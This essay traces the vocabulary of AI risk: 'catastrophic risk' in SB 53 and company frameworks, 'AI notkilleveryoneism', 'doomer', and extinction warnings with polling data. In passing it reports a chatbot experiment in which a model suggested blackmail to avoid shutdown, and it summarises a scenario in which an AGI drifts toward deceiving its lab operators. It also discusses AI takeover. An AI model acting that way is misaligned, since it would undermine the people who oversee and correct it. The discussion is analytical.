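Companies were using the term before California defined it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. The framework defined capability levels and the precautions each would require to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those precautions in place.

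SB 53 set thresholds of harm for "catastrophic risk", but Anthropic didn't adopt them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a footnote to the version that took effect in July 2026, the company explains that it uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate documents.

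Anthropic calls this the term's "plain meaning", but in plain English a flood or a factory fire can be catastrophic. It makes sense for the company to keep its meaning separate from the legal one, because a policy about the worst dangers would lose focus if it had to address every incident the law covers. But a reader who knows only the legal definition will think the term includes incidents that harm as few as 51 people.

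One part of the policy does specify a size of harm, by comparison with COVID-19. Anthropic plans stronger safeguards for models that could replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, if the consequences of those weapons could match or exceed those of COVID-19. That pandemic killed millions of people, so the harm is close in size to that of the influenza pandemic Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind.

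Elsewhere the policy sets thresholds by what a model can do rather than by how many people might die. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. Another is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. These questions are easier to investigate than the chance of extinction, though Anthropic admits it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

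OpenAI's April 2025 framework dealt with "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Although "severe" sounds milder than "catastrophic", this definition requires dozens of times as many victims as the preceding definition of "catastrophic". The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition mentions public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but gives no number.

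"Extreme risk" usually comes without a number too. Bengio wrote of "the most extreme risks, such as the possibility of human extinction", but only the word "extinction" indicates the size of the harm, because "extreme" could refer to almost anything.

The "frontier" in "frontier risk" describes the model, not the size of the harm. Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a model can cause minor harms, such as giving an offensive reply, and the legislature noted that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. Under the law, a state agency has to reconsider every year what should count as a frontier model, but it doesn't have to reconsider the figure of 50 people. The title of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also doesn't indicate how bad a harm has to be before the policy applies.

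| Source and term | Year | Minimum deaths or damage | Does it mention extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner, as Parson describes him: "catastrophic risk" | 2004 | No number, but the worst case ends civilization, humanity or life on Earth | Yes |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: "global catastrophic risk" | 2008 | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is not | Yes, as an especially severe case |
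| Hendrycks and colleagues: "catastrophic risk" | 2023 | No number ("vast numbers of people") | Yes |
| Bengio: "catastrophic risk" | 2023 | No number | Yes |
| EU AI Act: "systemic risk" | 2024 | No number | Not in the definition |
| OpenAI: "severe harm" | 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in the definition |
| State of California: "catastrophic risk" | 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
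| Anthropic: "catastrophic risk" | 2026 | No number | Yes, as "existential threats" |

### From 51 people to everyone

"Catastrophic" is used for disasters as small as California's threshold of 50 victims and as large as extinction, which would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today. The largest would have 160 million times as many victims as the smallest, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of those orders of magnitude lie below the line that Bostrom and Cirkovic drew. The pandemic they counted as catastrophic would kill 200,000 times as many people as California's threshold, and extinction would kill 800 times as many as that pandemic. Even the earthquake they ruled out as too small would kill 200 times as many people as California's threshold.

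The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway falls in the lower part of the range. Members of a religious cult that aimed to bring about the end of the world released poison on several trains. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with the attack, and give the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. If a frontier model gave terrorists expert-level help to carry out the same attack now, the harm would easily exceed California's threshold, because serious injuries count towards it. By Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, it would be a local disaster.

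In a 2023 online discussion about what to call the field, a commenter predicted that people would weaken "catastrophic risk" by applying it to situations where dozens die, rather than millions or billions. California's legislature applied it that way two years later. The commenter thought "existential risk" was a safer choice, though it could be weakened too. The commenter also argued that a mainstream word would reliably mean catastrophe only if the idea of catastrophe from AI also became mainstream, and that people should expect any such word to weaken until then.

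The prediction was right about the number, but "water down" may be unfair to the law. The law applies to harm to "more than 50 people", which includes human extinction. That threshold determines when duties begin and doesn't describe the worst case.

A low threshold has advantages even for someone who cares only about extinction. Companies have to report harm from a catastrophic risk within 15 days, a requirement that would be useless if only extinction counted, because no one would survive to make the report. Any warning before a much larger disaster will probably be a smaller disaster, so someone who fears extinction would want the government to hear about a model that evades control and kills 60 people. Regulators can also establish that 60 people died, whereas they would have to guess whether the same model could have killed everyone.

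However, the definition doesn't cover every route to extinction. The harm has to come from a single incident, such as an engineered plague. That excludes Kasirzadeh's slow collapse and Critch and Krueger's imagined economy of companies that gradually uses up what people need to live. The exemption for the federal government would probably exclude a disaster that began with a lawful military use of AI. A permanent dictatorship that killed hardly anyone might not qualify either, though Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe.

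SB 53 also allows companies to set several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require it. A company could put 51 deaths and eight billion in the same category, prepare carefully for cyberattacks, chemical weapons and models that evade control, and probably comply with the law without ever mentioning extinction. Using one category matters little for precautions that work at every scale, such as keeping thieves from copying a model. But a plan that relies on learning from accidents may be adequate for a disaster that kills 51 people and useless for one that kills everyone.

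Death tolls are also a poor measure of what many of these people fear. The two nuclear wars that Parfit compared, one killing 99% of people and the other killing everyone, have almost the same death toll. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. Setting a minimum number of deaths makes "catastrophic risk" more precise, but no minimum, however high, can measure the loss of humanity's future.

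California therefore seems to be using an ordinary phrase for a different purpose, not diluting it. The legislature never offered "catastrophic risk" as a name for extinction, and it printed its definition in the law. Confusion is more likely when people repeat the phrase without the definition. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses a low catastrophic risk. Under California's definition, even an incident with 51 victims is unlikely. Under Anthropic's, the company could expect several such incidents and still be telling the truth. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them some reason to say which definition they are using. A journalist who reports the announcement has no such duty and may not know that there are two definitions.

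## "AI notkilleveryoneism"

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is Yudkowsky's name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. It is deliberately awkward, in the hope that nobody with a smaller concern would want to use it. The name also makes the scale of the harm clear, whereas "catastrophic risk" could mean 51 deaths or eight billion unless the speaker gives a number.

### How the name is supposed to work

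"AI safety" and "alignment" broadened largely because people with other concerns wanted to use the words, but those people have little reason to want "notkilleveryoneism". A company that announced progress in it would lead customers to wonder how dangerous its previous model was. A researcher who works on preventing car crashes would have trouble claiming the name, because a car couldn't kill everyone.

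The name is also self-explanatory, which was never true of "alignment", although newcomers may have to read "notkilleveryoneism" twice. A speaker in a hurry might drop "existential" from "AI existential safety", but wouldn't drop "not" from "notkilleveryoneism", because that would reverse the meaning.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism" for much the same reason. The obvious drawback is that a name that puts off the wrong people will also put off many of the right ones.

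The protection isn't complete, either. Like "existential safety", the name refers to an outcome, not a method, so someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions could sincerely believe this helps keep everyone alive and claim the name for their work. Opponents can also use an ugly name as easily as a dignified one, and will find it easier to mock.

### Who coined it, and when

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium Magazine, January 31, 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor credits Yudkowsky with coining "AI notkilleveryoneism" to establish "a name that could not be co-opted". A participant in a forum discussion about the word "doomer" also credits Yudkowsky, and describes a campaign to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with the new name. Neither says when Yudkowsky coined the term, and his first post using it is hard to trace.

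The earliest dated use that is easy to find is in *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023), published on MIRI's website on March 21, 2023, which begins by describing "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Soares didn't explain the word, so presumably expected readers to know it. It was probably still quite new, because in October 2022 Soares, posting as So8res, had written that "alignment" might soon need a replacement, which would be odd if colleagues were already using one. This weakly suggests that the word dates from late 2022 or early 2023, but Soares may have already known it in October and not yet liked it.

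The post illustrates the problems that the name was for. Johnson and Anand summarize its main example in *Deep Deceptiveness*, a set of slides on the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology website. An early AGI, which its developers have trained against every hint of deceptiveness, is trying to design a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. People in a laboratory check its instructions before carrying them out. When the AGI considers what might go wrong, it finds that its instructions could tie up the lab for 200 years. Its training blocks the specific thought of cutting the operators out, but not the general thought of starting a separate line of reasoning about the delay. That reasoning can begin to move the AGI toward deceiving people.

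Soares complained that the published plans of OpenAI, DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic didn't discuss this problem. Those plans were also about "alignment", so the new word made it clearer which alignment problem he meant.

In the forum discussion of "doomer", someone asked who was supposed to have taken over the older name, "AI safety". A reply quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that the term now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". The person who quoted him guessed that he was referring to Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the harms of existing AI, and researchers with similar views. Another participant thought Yudkowsky was simply wrong, because people usually call that work "AI ethics".

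At least one outsider could not reliably keep the two apart, which strengthens the case for a new name. *AI safety*, a November 2023 note on a personal website, is skeptical of plans to align a future superintelligence and more worried about people using AI against other people. It laments how much effort it takes to tell whether a text about AI safety is about "DAIR or LessWrong". (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.) The note suggests no better terms, although eight months earlier Soares had used a word that would have removed the confusion.

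### Where it spread

The name was most popular among people who already shared in-jokes. Zvi Mowshowitz used it in a newsletter about AI, and a social media account that posts memes about the danger adopted it as a name. In May 2023, a blogger published a short post titled *AI Notkilleveryoneism*. The blogger was pleased that people could suddenly talk about the subject after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development and Yudkowsky's reply to it.

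Forum users kept using the word for years. In a later exchange about whether to stigmatize AI developers, one participant argued that most of humanity was already on board with "AI Notkilleveryoneism" and only needed to learn that it was the majority. The other participant, who had cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed, was "extremely confused" that the cause seemed to be both a tiny minority and a majority.

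The suffix "-ism" is probably the cause, because it can refer to an opinion or to a movement, as in "environmentalism". Here, many people held the opinion, but the movement was small. Most people in the survey had presumably never heard the word, though they had agreed with a sentence about "the risk of extinction from AI".

Even people who liked the term's meaning had doubts about its form. One forum participant wanted to rename the Alignment Forum to some "easy-to-say" variation on "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum", because that had always been the forum's intended subject. This participant got the word slightly wrong, as did another who wrote "notkilleverybodyism". The exact spelling may not matter, but the word is hard to search for and awkward in formal use.

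The word hardly appears outside these circles, and Yudkowsky left it out when writing for the general public. His TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) appeared in the same month as Soares's post, when the word was already available. In it, he estimated that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take 30 years, and he expressed the word's meaning in ordinary English by explaining that he meant safe "in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'".

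Other people replaced "AI notkilleveryoneism" with older terms. TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) calls him a founder of the field of "AI alignment". Soares had written "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", but Johnson and Anand's classroom slides kept only the bracketed term, as "AI Alignment". Legislators have kept to "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and academic authors mostly have too.

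### Did it fail?

Landau-Taylor wrote that the name "unsurprisingly" failed to catch on among the people it was meant to describe. He is a critic of the movement, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* pointed out that he had belonged to the wider rationalist community for some time, so he would probably have noticed if people he knew were using the name for themselves.

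Some evidence counts against him. MIRI's executive director used the word in the first sentence of a technical post. Some people outside the movement also took it for the movement's real name. The blogger nostalgebraist, for example, wrote that people who expect AI to be disastrous "call their position 'notkilleveryoneism'". Andreessen had noticed the word by June 2023, though he added that few people had adopted it.

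But most of the evidence supports the verdict. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who defended the word against nostalgebraist, said in the comments that he doesn't use it himself. A long post asking people to stop saying "doomer" proposed several alternatives but didn't mention notkilleveryoneism, as one of its critics pointed out. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger's history of what this community has called its work, includes "AI existential safety" and "AI security" but not Yudkowsky's word. The word seems to have caught on as a nickname for the problem but not as a name for the field.

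Landau-Taylor's history of the names is less reliable than his verdict. In his account, the movement first called itself "AI safety", lost that name to factions with smaller concerns, switched to "AI alignment" to avoid a public fight, lost that too, and then got "AI notkilleveryoneism" from Yudkowsky. But MIRI adopted "alignment" before the meaning of "AI safety" had widened much, and Krueger thinks insiders widened it themselves. Many people also never abandoned "AI safety", so "rebranded" fits some individuals better than the whole movement. One reader of the essay accepted its general picture and called AI safety advocates "barely sentient" at keeping other groups from taking their labels.

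"AI notkilleveryoneism" seems to have kept its original meaning, as Yudkowsky wanted. This is only weak evidence that the name resists dilution, because hardly anyone with another purpose has tried to use it. "Alignment" also kept its meaning while only a few hundred people used it.

### Too silly to say in public

The most practical objection to the term is that people can't use it in serious meetings. A minister could set up an institute for AI safety, or even for AI existential safety, but probably not for AI notkilleveryoneism. It has at least nine syllables and sounds like a joke about a subject that many people already find hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky had run into this problem before, when he announced on April 1, 2022, that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. TIME's profile reported this as sincere, though the April Fools'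 Day date gave readers some reason to doubt it.

A similar argument broke out over "foom", an informal word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it surpasses humans almost at once. *Anti-foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* objects to this kind of vocabulary. The word goes back at least to a November 2008 post by the economist Robin Hanson and is still in use, so a silly name can last, although this one has lasted mainly among people who enjoy it.

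One commenter on that post replied that a silly name can still be powerful, citing "woke". The commenter thought activists had used the word to point to a threat and rally politicians, academics and voters against it. Even if so, those activists opposed what they called woke. A slightly ridiculous name is more useful to people who want others to reject something than to people who want others to join them, so the example explains the success of "doomer" better than it defends "notkilleveryoneism".

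A better defense of "AI notkilleveryoneism" is that it didn't have to be suitable for meetings. Two researchers who both fear extinction can use it to make clear that they aren't discussing offensive chatbots, and then write "existential risk" in the grant application. But the confusion over "AI safety" was worst among journalists, officials and the public, who never heard the new term.

### Whether AI would kill literally everyone

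Other objections are about what the word claims. In the post that Byrnes answered, nostalgebraist accused people who use the word of sounding more ordinary than they are. Everyone now alive is going to die anyway, nostalgebraist pointed out, probably within a century and whatever happens with AI. On this view, people who use the word are really worried about who or what will inherit the distant future, and they present this unusual philosophical concern in words that anybody would agree with.

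Byrnes answered in *Response to nostalgebraist* that people like him have two reasons to worry. They think the long future that such an AI would create might be bad, and they don't want an AI to murder them or their children. Notkilleveryoneism appeals only to the second reason, which an average person shares, while an average person may have no settled opinion about the first. Byrnes thought this was fine, because someone with several reasons for wanting a problem solved can start with the most intuitive one.

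This seems a good answer to nostalgebraist. The fact that everyone will eventually die is not much of an argument against preventing murder. But the answer only works if the intuitive reason is true and the AI really would kill everyone.

#### Takeover with survivors

A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that if AI systems with the wrong goals took over the world, the chance that they would kill every human being was less than 50%. An AI might be very slightly kind, just as humans probably wouldn't kill every last alien if they had the choice, and keeping some people alive would take very few of its resources. It might also spare people for strategic reasons, as part of a trade. The commenter didn't mean this to be comforting, and still saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die.

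To see why this matters for the name, suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50%, and the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 40%. The chance that AI kills everyone is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 30%. "Notkilleveryoneism" leaves out more than half of what this person fears, though Bostrom's "existential risk" covers nearly all of it if the takeover is permanent.

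The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had been somewhat disingenuous, because they often talk about literally everyone dying but concede other possibilities when pressed. Yudkowsky has said he sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares has been "somewhat persuaded" that it may be misleading to leave out futures in which an AI records people's brains and runs them later. The difference between these outcomes may matter little to someone who cares mainly about the distant future, which humanity loses either way, but it matters a great deal to a listener who mostly wants to stay alive. Some people even expect AI to end up in full control and humans to live well under it, so for them the only question is whether it will kill everyone.

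Byrnes replied that naming a problem is different from forecasting it. A person can work on notkilleveryoneism without claiming that extinction is likely. They can also argue that a takeover is more than 90% likely, which the commenter would at least be willing to discuss. The mistake would be to combine the two by saying that notkilleveryoneism matters because *this* problem is more than 90% likely to happen. Byrnes didn't think he had made that mistake, but he promised to be careful. He also edited his post to say that "doomers" are unhappy about "the possibility of" AI killing all humans.

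The distinction is sound, since people who work on fire safety don't have to believe that most buildings will burn down. But it doesn't answer the commenter's further objection, that the name describes an outcome many of its users don't consider typical. Someone who wanted to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining power could call this "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". A listener would ask whether Putin was expected to kill everyone in the United States. The person would have to say no, and explain that the real worry was a terrible war and bad people holding power for a long time.

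The force of this point depends on who is speaking. Yudkowsky's word accurately describes the fear of people who think a takeover would almost certainly kill everybody, but people who share the commenter's estimate would do better with "AI takeover". The word seems designed for the first group, though the movement also includes plenty of people in the second.

#### Fates other than death

The name also leaves out disasters in which nobody dies, such as a permanent dictatorship. Taken literally, it even leaves out a disaster in which an AI kills all but a few thousand people. Everyone who uses the word would still count that as a failure, so they must be relying on listeners not to take it too literally, even though the name was supposed to need no interpretation.

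Although people could now discuss AI killing everyone, the blog post from May 2023 still called it "weird to talk about the stakes being higher than merely killing all humans". The post doesn't specify the higher stakes, which might be the many generations who would never be born, or some fate worse than death.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger leave out the strange futures that philosophers worry about, so no one has to argue about which of those futures would count.

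### "Doomer"

"Notkilleveryoneism" is a name for a problem, and people who argue about AI also need a name for those who worry about it. "Notkilleveryoneist" was never likely to become that name. According to Landau-Taylor, the group's rhetorical opponents supplied "AI doomer", which by 2025 was the only widely understood name. He apologized for using it in his essay because many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, but said he had no other clear, short name.

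The press was using the label "AI doomer" by 2024. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) calls the "AI doomer" narrative one of the most prominent accounts of AGI in the popular media. The article accuses the doomers of being some of the AI industry's biggest champions. The label fits people who warn of extinction while building AI, even though it is an odd name for AI developers.

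People called doomers reacted to the label in different ways. Byrnes sometimes uses it for himself, though he admits that this is probably bad for clear thinking and public relations, "But also: it sounds cool." *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that far too few people are working on the problem but that it can be solved, so its author denies being "an Eliezer-style doomer". In some Berkeley offices where people work on AI risk, "doomer" became a normal name for a real cluster of opinions and often wasn't an insult.

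#### The case against the word

The fullest case against "doomer" comes from the LessWrong post that asked people to avoid it. The post first argued that the word turns a belief into an identity, so a person who stops thinking extinction is likely when the evidence changes also has to leave a group of friends. It is also easier to dismiss a person than an argument. The author admitted reacting with surprise when people gave unexpected estimates of the danger, which pressures them to conform.

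The second complaint was that outsiders had mostly chosen the word, and that it sounds like "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". The third was that nobody knows exactly whom it covers. The author asked a few people at a party and got three answers:

- Someone who puts the chance of doom at about 80% or higher.
- Anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about, even at 5%.
- A particular group of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

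In arguments about climate change, "doomer" often means someone who thinks it is too late to do anything. Few people who fear AI believe that, and even Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone, thinks it is worth trying to prevent extinction. Like the names it is used against, "doomer" has also broadened in meaning. People have applied it to the view that AI will leave artists unemployed, and even to the view that AI is "doomed" never to become very capable.

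Bensinger proposed more exact labels, based on how likely a person thinks doom is. Someone whose estimate is below 2% would be an "AGI risk fractionalist", from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above that "AGI-grim". The labels are clear, but no such alternative has gained traction. Using them also requires knowing other people's estimates, and a journalist on a deadline usually doesn't know them.

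#### "I'll pick rude"

A critic of the movement replied to the post that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a significant political program, so others would of course talk about it and need a name for it. The options were "AI safety", which Yudkowsky's side now said referred to other people, and "doomer", which was rude. "I don't want to be inaccurate or rude," the critic explained, but if forced to choose, "then I'll pick rude". The critic said that finding a better name was the movement's job, and would be happy to use one if its members ever agreed on it.

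The critic thought "notkilleveryoneism" didn't count because it wasn't suitable. The critic didn't mind the post's suggestion, "AI pessimist", but predicted that other people would take it over as they had "AI safety". Another commenter thought the term already fitted the wrong people. Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are very pessimistic about AI, but they harshly criticize the idea that it will kill everyone. Several participants liked "MIRI-style pessimist", which is precise but covers only one part of the movement.

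Others doubted that the choice of word mattered much. One thought that the way posts spread on social media makes people tribal, and that politer vocabulary wouldn't change this. Another thought the only purpose of such a label was to make an argument easy to ignore, so people should recognize it as a slur and not take the speaker seriously. But some people used the word about themselves, so this can't be true of everyone who uses it.

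The critic was right that other people will name a group that has no agreed name, and an ugly name that the group's own members avoid won't prevent this. But a writer with room for a few more words doesn't have to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and can say "people who think AI may cause human extinction". The original post even counts the extra length as an advantage, because it makes talking about a group instead of an idea take slightly more effort.

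Not every opponent needed the word "doomer" to make clear whom they meant. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to critics who had told them that their work at the AI company Mechanize would destroy the world. They called these critics "the AI safety community" and described Yudkowsky as its central figure, so readers were unlikely to think they meant people who work on preventing car crashes.

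## Warning of extinction without a new name, 2023 to 2026

People can warn that AI could kill everyone without giving the danger a name. Several of the most prominent warnings since 2023 have been worded this way, including a public statement, a book title and, in September 2026, a researcher's resignation post that drew more than 100 million views.

### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like the fight against pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics,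 climate change and nuclear technology. No leaders from Meta had signed.

A preamble explained why the statement was so brief. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble as saying that it "can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks", an obstacle that a short statement might overcome. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The center's press release also called it crucial to address the harms that AI already causes.

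None of this explains why the center wrote "extinction" rather than "existential risk". The choice presumably helped because a scientist who studies pandemics could understand and sign the statement without knowing Bostrom's definition of "existential risk".

The 2023 statement is harder to dilute than a label. A researcher can call work on car crashes "AI safety" without changing the phrase, but would have to remove "extinction" to make the statement cover car crashes, and anyone could see that the statement had changed. Its vaguest words are "societal-scale risks", which Critch had proposed in 2020 for very bad outcomes other than extinction, but here they describe only the dangers to which extinction from AI is compared. The fixed wording has also let pollsters put exactly the same claim to different groups of people for years.

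But the fixed wording doesn't commit the signatories to much. The statement contains no probability of extinction and no remedy, so people who put the chance at 1% or at 90% can sign it equally honestly. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed and went on building more powerful models. The statement's lack of detail probably helped the center collect so many famous names.

A sentence also can't serve as the name of a field, a job or a budget line. The organization behind the statement is called the Center for AI Safety, and its press release invites readers to learn more about "AI safety" and subscribe to a newsletter on the subject. A university hiring someone to work on the problem would have to shorten the sentence to a label such as "AI extinction risk", and colleagues could shorten that too.

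### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had already tried to put the killing of everyone into the name of a field, with "AI notkilleveryoneism". The book's title expresses the same idea in a sentence of six ordinary words, and readers don't have to adopt a label. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in the spring of 2026, misquotes the last two words as "Everybody Dies" in one place, but the meaning stays the same.

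The book's title makes a much stronger claim than the 2023 statement. Byrnes had distinguished naming a problem from forecasting it, and the title does both. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a one in ten chance of killing everyone could sign the center's statement but would have to disagree with the title. So the title can't come to mean milder harms, but not everyone who worries about extinction can accept it.

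Before the book came out, Soares made a general argument for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wrote that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so if a speaker treats the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful, they will too. By cowardice he meant leaving out the content, not speaking in a mild tone. He described a dinner where he encouraged people to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

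Soares's main policy example was SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they didn't do so. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in an even milder form. Soares thought politicians had taken it for routine regulation of a normal industry, because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admitted that both of them had read the outcome as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle the matter.

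He put more weight on how early readers received the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. People who agree to endorse a book aren't a representative sample, but the result surprised the friend who had worked on SB 1047. The friend still pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023. A reader of the essay raised a different worry, that speakers shouldn't act as if a belief were obvious when their audience doesn't find it obvious.

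Blunt wording seems to attract attention. The Inquirer describes a YouTube video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. This is only one video, but it suggests that plain warnings have the opposite problem to labels, which tend to be diluted to cover milder cases. People competing for an audience have a reason to make each sentence more alarming than the last.

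Opponents have also blamed such language for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* responds that decades of warnings about the existential stakes of climate change haven't produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. That seems right, but the accusation is easier to make against "everyone dies" than against "AI existential safety".

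### How the public hears the words

No experiment seems to have compared "extinction", "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "AI safety" as ways of describing the same danger. Three online pilot studies come closest, but they measured how much people liked a cause or its name, not what they thought the name meant.

In one of these studies, about 2,100 American adults rated causes on a seven-point scale. Roughly a third saw only names such as "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", a third saw only descriptions, and the rest saw both. Most names shown alone scored substantially lower than their descriptions, apparently because people stayed neutral about names they couldn't interpret. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular even without a description. In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated names together with descriptions, and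 "AI safety" averaged 6.00 out of 7 against 5.95 for "global catastrophic risk reduction". On those figures, about 51% of people would be expected to rate "AI safety" higher.

The remaining study varied the description. About 1,400 Americans read either that a movement wanted to make advanced AI safe through research and regulation, or that it wanted to prevent threats that could lead to human extinction. Across eight causes, the bolder descriptions were generally less popular. But for pandemics the two versions were about equally popular, even though the bolder one mentioned the destruction of humanity.

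There is more evidence about the 2023 statement itself, because pollsters could reuse it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it. The reasons people gave for disagreeing suggest that they had understood it, because a reader who took "AI safety" to be about cars would not have raised such objections to the claim. For example, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it may pose other risks, and 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control.

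Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collected other results for the same sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares also put it to people attending Soares's talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

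Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. This fits Soares's view that people will listen to blunt warnings. But these 15 had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, the speaker helped write the study, and there was no comparison audience that heard the same case in milder language.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against leading with extinction. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing which of four messages were the most and least compelling for prompting actions like signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Even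 among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of their own death, and so may notice the book's title but then dismiss it. They didn't test the title, and they compared different dangers, not different words for one danger. Their result also doesn't contradict the polls, because a person can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs.

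Some critics also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. It found that the existential risk narratives did not distract people from the immediate harms. If this holds up, it removes one objection to stating the extreme danger plainly. In the abstract, the same story is "existential" in one sentence and "catastrophic" in another.

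### Has "AI safety" come full circle?

If usage has "come full circle", as Krueger claims in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, people who fear extinction may not need another name. "AI safety" would again usually mean preventing extinction, and they would have regained their old name without campaigning for it.

A small sample of 14 news items from eight outlets, published from September to November 2026, gives partial support. Five are complete articles, and the rest are headlines, summaries or opening lines. Ten of the 14 are about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

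Coverage of Coxon that used the term "AI safety" mostly used it in the narrow sense. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes his resignation to "concerns about the safety of AI" and explains that he thinks the technology could end humanity. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), refers to the same warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) opens with existential risks, later reports that President Trump had "turned aside questions about AI safety", and treats the backlash over jobs and electricity bills as a separate matter.

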